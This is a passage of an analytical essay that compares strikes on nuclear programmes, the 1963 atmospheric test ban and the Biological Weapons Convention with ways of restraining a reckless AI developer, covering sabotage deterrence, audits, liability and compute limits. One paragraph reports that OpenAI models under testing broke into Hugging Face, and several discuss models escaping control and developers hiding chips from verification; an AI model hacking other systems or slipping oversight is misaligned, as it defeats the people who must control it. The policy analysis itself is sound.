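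In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. A month later, inspectors still had no access to the key facilities, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

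Iran has made no visible repairs in sixteen months, so the shortest estimates of the delay look too low for large-scale enrichment. This doesn't show how long rebuilding would take, because Iran may have been waiting for the threat of further attacks to pass. President Trump has repeatedly said he is considering more strikes. Building a single bomb is also a much smaller task than rebuilding the whole programme. The 60 percent uranium has already been through most of the enrichment a bomb requires, so a small hidden plant could finish the work if Iran recovered the material. The delay to a first bomb is therefore still unknown.

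The effect on Iran's resolve is also uncertain. Grossi said during the June 2025 attacks that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran's leaders might now decide that the programme isn't worth another war, or that only a finished bomb would have protected them.

### Whether strikes warn others off

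Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not deter Syria from building a reactor or Iran from building enrichment plants. Both built in secret, and Iran put its second enrichment plant inside a mountain. According to a thesis described by History News Network, the strike brought a one-time benefit, because later targets would be dispersed and better protected.

Preventive attacks showed an increasing trend from 1942 to 2023, according to Horschig's replication data for the paper *Turning a Blind Eye*. This may suggest that earlier strikes did not frighten most governments away from nuclear programmes, since attackers might otherwise have found fewer targets over time. But attackers could also have become bolder. Deterrence could also be stronger than the visible cases suggest, because a government that never starts a programme for fear of attack leaves little evidence.

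### Which of these conditions AI computing meets

MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects with threats of sabotage, depends on attacks that work against a rival as strong as the attacker, and none of the nuclear cases is quite an example of that.

| Attack | How far the programme had got | What it depended on | Could the attacker strike again? | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–1944 | Years from a bomb | One plant | Yes, repeatedly | Germans killed captured commandos |
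| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | One reactor | Not at the secret sites that followed | None at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet running | One reactor | Probably | None |
| Stuxnet, about 2009 | Enrichment under way | Mostly one plant | Only with new malware | Possibly cyberattacks |
| Iran, 2025 | Uranium close to weapons grade | Several sites, some deep underground | Yes, in 2026 | Missiles at Israel and a US base |

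AI computing is concentrated enough that attackers could find it, but it may be too dispersed for them to destroy. Suppose Boris has ten equal data centres and his total computing power doubles every year (both figures are invented). Losing one centre would put him 55 days behind if he then grew at his usual rate. Losing five would set him back a year, and losing nine more than three years. A delay of 55 days would hardly matter to a nuclear programme, but it is slightly longer than the median lead at the top of the AI industry, so small attacks could change who is ahead without stopping anyone.

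How long the delay lasts depends on whether Boris can replace what he lost. He could move his training to data centres that normally serve customers, whereas a reactor does one job at one site. New chips would be harder to get if suppliers refused to sell to him, just as France declined to rebuild Osirak. The closest equivalent to the Norwegian plant is one of the few factories that can make the most advanced chips. But Anna probably buys from the same factories, so destroying them would delay her too.

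A late attack is much less useful against software. Iran's enriched uranium can be in only one place at a time, and rubble can trap it. A trained AI model is a set of files that Boris can copy to another country before an attack. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. If Anna fears his untested next model, she has to stop the training before it finishes, when she has the least evidence that the model would be dangerous. A later attack could limit how many copies he runs but probably couldn't eliminate the model.

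Private ownership could make an AI developer easier to discourage than Saddam was. A company has lenders, insurers and employees who may leave after an attack, and it can go bankrupt. But its government might respond by paying for new data centres and taking over the project, then running it with a much larger budget and more secrecy. The attack would also hurt people with no part in the race, because the same data centres may serve hospitals and banks, including some in the attacker's own country.

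The nuclear record is least reassuring about retaliation. Syria and Iraq could do little to Israel at the time, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's missile fire at Dimona, which missed. His and Kreps's findings also suggest that the United States and China would be unlikely to strike each other unless they had already fought, and they have not fought a war against each other since Korea.

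Even a successful strike on an AI project could leave Anna less able to see what Boris does next. Iraq moved its weapons work out of inspectors' sight after the 1981 strike, and Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed sites after the 2025 strikes. A government whose data centres had just been attacked would have little reason to admit foreign evaluators, and without them Anna would find it harder to tell whether she could safely slow down.

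## Bans on risks imposed on everyone: atmospheric tests and biological weapons

Rivals can agree to give up a dangerous method, but the agreement has to bind even the member that cares least about the harm. Rivals signed two such agreements during the Cold War. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

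### Fallout

A large nuclear explosion in the air lifts radioactive material into the stratosphere, where winds spread it for a year or so before it comes down. This material includes strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. The United Nations committee UNSCEAR estimated in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that atmospheric tests had deposited 604 petabecquerels of strontium-90 around the world. In the main testing years, about five times as much came down in the northern hemisphere as in the southern.

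The average person's yearly dose from all fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 by the 1990s. Natural radiation gives people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so even the worst year added less than 5 percent. But the dose reached almost everyone, including people whose governments had no bomb. The United States had about 6 percent of the world's population in 1963, so if fallout had spread evenly, an American government that counted only harm to its own citizens would have ignored about 94 percent of the harm.

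Researchers estimate the deaths from atmospheric tests by multiplying a tiny risk per person by an enormous number of people. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) starts with carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,700 years. UNSCEAR estimated its total dose to everyone who will ever be exposed at 26 million sieverts. At a cancer risk of 5 to 20 percent per sievert, that dose would cause 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers over thousands of years. About half would be fatal at the survival rates von Hippel cites, which gives 0.65 to 2.6 million deaths. Shorter-lived products such as strontium-90 add 4 million sieverts and, by the same arithmetic, 100,000 to 400,000 deaths.

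Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* gives a higher total of at least two million deaths from cancer and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. All these figures assume that risk is proportional to dose even at very small doses. They also depend on how many people will be alive thousands of years from now, and von Hippel's death toll depends on how good medicine will be then. Von Hippel accepts that nobody will ever be able to detect the extra cancers statistically.

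Estimates for the United States disagree even more. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *About Eighty Thousand Cancers in the United States* (2002) attributed about 80,000 American cancers, more than 15,000 of them fatal, to fallout from tests worldwide. In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2021), Meyers compared death rates in American counties that received different amounts of fallout. He attributed roughly 280,000 to 360,000 deaths within ten years to the Nevada tests alone, although these released less than 1 percent of the explosive energy of all atmospheric tests. Deaths in car accidents, which fallout should not affect, showed no such pattern. Still, the counties may have differed in other ways, and a result so far above earlier estimates needs independent confirmation.

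### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) lists 116 explosions in 1958, none in 1959 and three in 1960. All three were by France, which had just built its first bomb and had not promised to stop testing.

The moratorium was informal, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It exploded 58 bombs in the air or under water before the end of the year, including the largest ever tested, at 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed underground tests two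 weeks later but didn't test in the air again until April 1962, so preparing in secret had given the Soviet Union a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing.

American and Soviet tests released 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, according to von Hippel, or 60 percent of the energy from all atmospheric tests ever conducted. The two cleaner years of the pause were therefore followed by the two dirtiest. Nobody can say how much of the surge came from tests postponed during the pause and how much from the Berlin crisis.

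The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had heard the case against these tests from Andrei Sakharov, one of his own bomb designers, who had estimated in 1958 that the carbon-14 from 50 megatons of tests would seriously harm about 330,000 people. When Sakharov argued that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened. Khrushchev cared about his country's survival and thought the tests helped to deter an attack. But he knew about the fallout and gave it much less weight than the competition, so a ban would have to bind leaders like him.

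### A treaty that moved the race underground

In 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on atmospheric tests. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, and protests against fallout had spread. By then both countries had also completed their largest test series.

Countries could not hide atmospheric tests, because the fallout that harmed other countries also revealed the tests. American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting its debris over the Pacific. Underground tests were harder to identify because their vibrations could resemble those of a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 it asked for seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered at most three. Sakharov urged his government to break the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

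An earlier idea for making tests less harmful was to build cleaner bombs. Edward Teller persuaded Eisenhower that further testing would lead to weapons powered almost entirely by fusion, which produces little of the usual fallout. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out in 1957 that fusion also releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. The 50-megaton bomb got 97 percent of its energy from fusion, so it was "clean" in Teller's sense, but it still added carbon-14 to the air. Testing underground was better because the rock could hold nearly all the radioactive material.

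Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) prohibits nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that conducts it. The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. It created no inspectorate and set no penalties, and a member could leave on three months' notice.

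The following counts come from the Acronym Institute's yearly table, minus the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The atmospheric counts include the few underwater tests.

| Country | In the air, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | In the air, 1964–1996 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 455 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
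| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 459 | 141 | 69 | 1,377 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* also gives a total of 528 tests in the air, while UNSCEAR counts 543.

The three original members tested more often after the treaty, averaging about 41 tests a year between 1964 and 1992, up from about 36 between 1951 and 1958. The underground tests at the Nevada site alone released about 34 times as much energy as the earlier tests in the air there, according to Meyers. The treaty made it impractical to test the largest bombs at full power, but both sides were already turning to smaller warheads on more accurate missiles. Their combined stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

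The treaty greatly reduced one harm that the arms race imposed on everyone, but it did little to slow the race or reduce the far greater danger of nuclear war. Critics can fairly call this a small achievement in arms control, but a treaty that also stopped the race would have needed inspections that neither side was ready to accept, and fallout would have continued during the negotiations. Meyers estimates that the treaty may have saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. This is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that the United States would have exploded all the later Nevada bombs above ground, which he concedes the public would probably not have allowed.

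Letting the race continue also made the rule easier to keep, as the 20-year contest between Anna and Boris can illustrate. Boris expected a 0.60 share of everything if he alone used the risky method and 0.50 if nobody did, so without a substitute he would gain by secretly breaking a ban. Now suppose a safe method, open to both of them, provides 4 of the risky method's 5 extra points of yearly growth. Cheating would then gain him only 1 point a year on Anna, leaving him with 55 percent of everything if they survive. If he counts a destroyed world as zero, the 18 percent chance of disaster lowers his expected share to 0.45, so he is better off obeying even if nobody is watching. If he counts it as a draw, he would still cheat unless somebody could catch him.

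Members broke the treaty's lesser rule about debris. In January 1965, a Soviet underground explosion released debris that reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation but did not leave the treaty. The United Nations notes that underground tests can produce considerable debris if they vent to the surface, though fully contained tests release very little.

### France, China and the World Court

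France and China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both had started late, and a ban on tests in the air would have made it harder for them to catch up. France already knew how to test underground, having done so 13 times in Algeria between 1961 and 1966, but it went back to testing in the air when it moved its programme to the Pacific in 1966. Testing underground would have been safer, but France had not promised to do it and would have had to prepare a new site.

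Together, China and France added 31 megatons to the 409 already released, or about 7 percent of the final total. Their tests still became the main source of new fallout as the earlier material settled. According to UNSCEAR, Chinese tests produced most of the strontium-90 that fell in the northern hemisphere from 1968 to 1988. In the southern hemisphere, France was the largest source from 1968 to 1976.

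Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973. The following month, the court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, did not appear, and conducted 15 more atmospheric tests that year and the next. During 1974, French officials announced that future tests would be underground. In December, the court ruled by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France, so the court no longer needed to decide whether the tests had been unlawful.

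France kept its word, although the lawsuit may not have been the reason. France also faced protests and trade boycotts, and by 1974 it had an alternative site almost ready. New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, when France began a new series of underground tests. The court refused because its earlier judgment concerned only tests in the air, so once again an agreement to stop the fallout did not limit the nuclear competition.

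Nobody sued China, which didn't accept the court's authority. It carried out the world's last acknowledged atmospheric test in October 1980 and promised in 1986 not to conduct any more. The treaty's members had put up with the two holdouts for 17 years without resuming their own atmospheric tests. They could do this because neither country came close to overtaking them. If one of the holdouts had been leading the arms race, the members might have resumed testing in the atmosphere.

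A possible violation involving two members also brought no penalty under the treaty. In September 1979 an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the southern oceans. The Arms Control Association says there is strong evidence of a test, likely by Israel with South African help. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists both countries as signatories. No government has officially confirmed the test.

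### A ban without inspectors

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests needed no inspectors because wind carried radioactive debris to other countries, which could detect it. Biological weapons leave little evidence until someone releases them. The fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy an incriminating culture in an afternoon.

The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in November 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and they worried that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to build. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose, which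 is much harder to establish than whether a country has tested a nuclear bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the convention's three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all had vetoes. No member did so until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

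In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. Its scientists, and others in separate military laboratories, secretly worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant strains. Some estimates put the whole programme's peak workforce above 60,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, said after he defected that the military kept 20 tonnes of smallpox virus ready for use. No outsider has been able to check that figure, and defectors may have reasons to exaggerate, but other evidence confirms that the programme was very large.

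### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there and raised the matter in 1980. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, considered the Soviet explanation plausible.

Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. They interviewed survivors and victims' families and plotted where patients had been during the day. Of the 77 patients they identified, 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown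 in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern. The paper estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores, and perhaps only a few milligrams.

The dead were Soviet citizens, so in this case the country that cheated suffered the harm. A smallpox leak could have been far worse for everyone, because smallpox spreads from person to person, which anthrax rarely does, and most countries stopped vaccinating after health workers eradicated the disease in the late 1970s. Soviet weapons scientists were therefore imposing a risk on other countries even if their government never intended to use the virus.

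The deaths at Sverdlovsk didn't expose the wider programme. Western governments learned its scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been cheating for more than 17 years. In 1961, its secret preparations for atmospheric tests had given it a head start of about eight months on the United States. If cheating had brought the same benefit each month, the germ programme would have brought more than 25 times the benefit of the test preparations.

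### What two decades of cheating bought

The programme brought the Soviet Union little actual benefit. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and the Soviet government couldn't use the programme as a bargaining chip without admitting that it had broken its word. It already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy any opponent. Germ weapons might have helped it in a long war, but no such war happened. The programme added no territory or markets, and it didn't prevent the Soviet collapse in 1991.

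The Soviet biological weapons programme did benefit some people inside the country. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind under Stalin, when the state suppressed genetics, and military money helped to rebuild it. Managers and scientists gained budgets, housing and careers, which may explain why the programme lasted so long without a clear military purpose.

Suspicion also kept the Soviet biological weapons program going. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted. An inspection system might have shown him this 15 years earlier, though it would not have stopped a government that wanted the weapons regardless.

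This outcome supports Christiano's doubt that dangerous methods bring much influence, but only for methods that kill people without making their owners richer. A growth maximizer like Boris might have closed Biopreparat to save money. If he had instead hidden a method that increased his growth every year, he would have gained from it for the same 17 years.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it shut down. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but it never opened the military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years. The United States maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

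### Attempts to add inspections

After these discoveries, members spent six years negotiating a protocol to the convention. The 2001 draft would have made governments declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the measures would expose American defence research and company secrets without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

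Such visits would be more likely to find a large programme than a small one. In an invented example, a country declares 1,000 sites and inspectors choose 20 at random each year. If one site is illegal, they have only about a one-in-three chance of visiting it within 20 years. If 40 sites are illegal, as they might be in a programme on the Soviet scale, the inspectors have a 56 percent chance of visiting at least one in the first year. They could still fail to recognize what they saw, and a government could leave its worst sites off the list. The American objection is therefore much stronger for a small secret laboratory than for another Biopreparat.

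The United States also had research it wanted to keep secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this legal because its purpose was protective. An inspector who found the same device in another country would have had good reason to suspect a weapon.

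Members tried again in December 2022 by creating a working group whose subjects include verification. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025 and must report before the next review conference, due no later than 2027. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create two smaller bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical cooperation. It missed its 2025 target, and in 2026 the convention still has no inspectors.

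President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software could compare equipment purchases, scientific papers and satellite images, and might detect a programme as large as the Soviet one. It couldn't establish why someone had bought a particular fermenter, and the convention has no inspectors to investigate.

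### Why one ban held better than the other

| Feature | Tests in the air | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what members gave up | Moderate in 1963, since the largest test series were complete | Low for the United States, apparently higher for the Soviet Union |
| Ease of detection | High, from outside the country | Low, even from inside a laboratory |
| Safer substitute | Underground tests | Nuclear deterrence for states that had it, and research on defences |
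| Treatment of non-members | Free to continue, though France faced a lawsuit and boycotts | Free to continue, but many had promised under a 1925 treaty not to use germ weapons |
| Penalties | None in the treaty, but others could resume tests | None automatic, and a veto could block an investigation |

The clearest difference between the two treaties is how easily violations could be detected. Neither treaty contained a real penalty, but a Soviet test in the air would have freed the United States to respond with its own. The threat was credible because American commanders had made readiness to resume such tests a condition of their support for the treaty. Nobody could respond to a germ weapons programme they couldn't see. But two cases can't isolate the effect of detection, and testing in the air also had the better substitute.

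Better detection might not have been enough to stop violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States suspected a Soviet violation from 1980 and did little more than protest. The test ban was protected by the threat that if one side resumed testing, the other would too. The United States had no comparable threat to make over biological weapons because it didn't want to build them again.

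A sceptic could say that the details of these treaties hardly mattered because states ban only what they don't much want. Nixon had given up biological weapons two and a half years before he signed the convention, and Kennedy and Khrushchev stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after finishing the largest series in history. Both bans also suited countries that were already ahead. The test ban put latecomers such as France and China at a disadvantage, and the convention prohibited a weapon that poorer countries might have been able to afford.

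The sceptic is largely right about the United States in 1969, although American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could work over very large areas. The test ban fits the sceptic's argument less well, because the Soviet Union had wanted open-air tests badly enough to break the moratorium in 1961. It had also carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1963, against 132 by the United States, so the ban forced it to learn a technique its rival had already practised. The Soviet leadership also wanted germ weapons when it signed the convention, so states do sometimes ban things they want, although in this case the Soviet Union went on to violate the ban.

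How much a state wants a dangerous method also depends on the alternatives. In 1958, giving up tests in the air would have meant giving up nearly all tests. Once engineers had learned to contain explosions underground, a state could stop testing in the air and continue underground, at extra expense and with a limit on the size of the explosions. Their work made the ban acceptable to Khrushchev without changing how much he cared about fallout.

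After 1963 the nuclear powers also tried to ban underground tests, their substitute for atmospheric ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but according to the Arms Control Association it has never taken effect, because nine of the countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists only North Korean tests after 1998. By the late 1990s the established powers had conducted about 2,000 tests and could study their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, so they were again giving up something they could largely replace.

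None of these bans prohibited a method that a country considered essential, could not replace and could not use secretly. They therefore provide little evidence of how long a ban would hold if violations were visible but obeying it meant falling steadily behind.

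## Rules that would bind a reckless AI developer

A developer that gives up a faster way to build AI could fall steadily behind, so what a rule requires matters a lot. An audit rule would require Boris to run Anna's test and show someone the result. A limit would stop both of them from training the successor too quickly, or at all. A liability rule would let Boris skip the test but make him pay for any harm.

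All of these rules can work even if Boris doesn't care about a catastrophe. He cares about money, chips and permission to sell, so a rule can influence him by putting those at risk, as long as the penalty comes before the disaster. If no penalty would deter him, a government can still prevent him from getting the chips.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). The accord isn't limited to careful developers, since xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index that July. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also failed, did not sign.

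Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
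3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The accord's coverage of training is a strength, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. But the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Auditors judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

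The White House added dates after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

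Boris could sign all this and carry on much as before, since he would choose and pay his own auditor. A 2013 study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan examined this arrangement among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. AI audits could be arranged the same way, but pollution is much easier to measure than the chance that a model will escape control.

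### Why better audits leave the race running

The accord followed suggestions from technology executives that frontier development should slow down, but it does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the modelled race between three companies, because each company still gains as much by arriving early as it did before.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. Gan tests how much by raising the share of computing power that every company must spend on safety research.

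| Required safety share | Capability research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the safety share by five lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance would have fallen to about 46 percent (an estimate interpolated from Gan's other results). Faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining danger comes from the original pace, which gives safety research too little time.

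The model probably overestimates how much companies would speed up. In the last row of the table, racing companies spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this only because Gan gives them no income from customers during the race. The model also leaves out the most useful thing an auditor could do, which is to find a dangerous fault and stop the training run. The accord doesn't give auditors the power to do this.

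A required share for safety research would barely slow a company indifferent to catastrophe. Under Gan's formulas, with a 25 percent share, it would finish in 15.8 months instead of 14.6. Boris could shorten that delay by counting ordinary product work as safety research.

### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law helps a cautious developer more by making public what a reckless competitor claims to be doing than by deterring that competitor.

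The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. If Boris's wealth about equalled his yearly revenue, a 3 percent fine would cancel only seven months of the gain from a method that adds 5 percentage points to his yearly growth. The Commission can also restrict a model or make its developer withdraw it from the European market, which would hurt him more.

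However, the Act mostly does not regulate research until a model reaches the market. American federal vetting has a similar gap. According to Newsday (2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Participation is voluntary. Boris could avoid both the Act and the vetting by keeping his successor inside the company and using it to design the next one.

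The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Turning the four layers into law would let the government punish a company that ignored them, but, as Gan points out, each company would still choose its own speed.

### Making developers pay for the danger

Liability would let a developer choose its own precautions, which is useful when regulators know less than the company. Liability fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns or leaves nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $500 billion deploys a model that has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $5 billion.

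Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company's tests. American nuclear plants have worked this way since 1957. Their operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool if one of them has a large accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. But an insurer that owes at most $16 billion would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $16 billion one, and would never pay anything for human extinction, so it would base its prices and conditions mainly on smaller, more common accidents.

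Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would make the developer pay for the larger danger as well. Suppose the company's model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same fault. Damages of $475 billion for that accident would raise the expected payment from $5 billion to the full $100 billion (0.2 × 475 + 5). If the chance of the smaller accident is only 10 percent, the damages would have to be $950 billion, more than the company owns.

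Near-miss damages would influence Boris even if he counts a destroyed world as a draw with Anna, because he would pay them in a world that survived, while Anna kept her money. They would also make insurance more useful, since an insurer who might have to pay them would want to see his tests before selling him cover.

Courts would struggle to base punitive damages on how close an incident came to catastrophe, because nobody can yet estimate that reliably. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional. If the warning accident did $1 billion of damage, the award would usually have to stay below $10 billion. Boris would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the rule would need whistleblower protections and heavy penalties for concealment. It also can't deter a danger that gives no warning before the disaster.

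### Limits on training and how to verify them

A limit on development can work even if a disaster would leave no one alive to collect compensation. Under a draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed by outside estimates. Existing applications could stay in use.

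States would have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a group at that threshold would take about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone cheating would need a much larger hidden cluster or many small ones. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and because few factories make the best chips. Inspectors who found one would still need to tell whether its chips were serving customers or training a new model.

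A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), a permitted training run could achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much computing power at the start. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be harder to police than the number of chips and would restrict what scientists may study. MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

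The stricter the limit, the less cheating inspectors can tolerate. Under the common rule in Gan's main scenario, each company may put only 0.06 percent of its computing power into capability research. Suppose Boris hid 1.5 percent of his chips, the fraction that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would leave untracked, and used them all for capability research. By Gan's formulas, he would finish in 42 months instead of 69, and his chance of winning the commercial prize, barring catastrophe, would rise from 33 to 79 percent.

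Boris would gain much less from the same cheating under a milder limit. Under a common rule that may delay the companies by at most 12 months, each can spend 7.7 percent of its computing power on capability research. If Boris secretly spent another 1.5 percent, he would finish little more than a month sooner and raise his chance of winning the prize by about 2 percentage points. A mild limit is therefore far easier to enforce, but in this scenario it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under the stricter limit. These estimates assume that his hidden computing power grows as fast as everyone else's, which would be difficult if governments controlled the supply of new chips.

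### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on speed or capability. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

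Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details about what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

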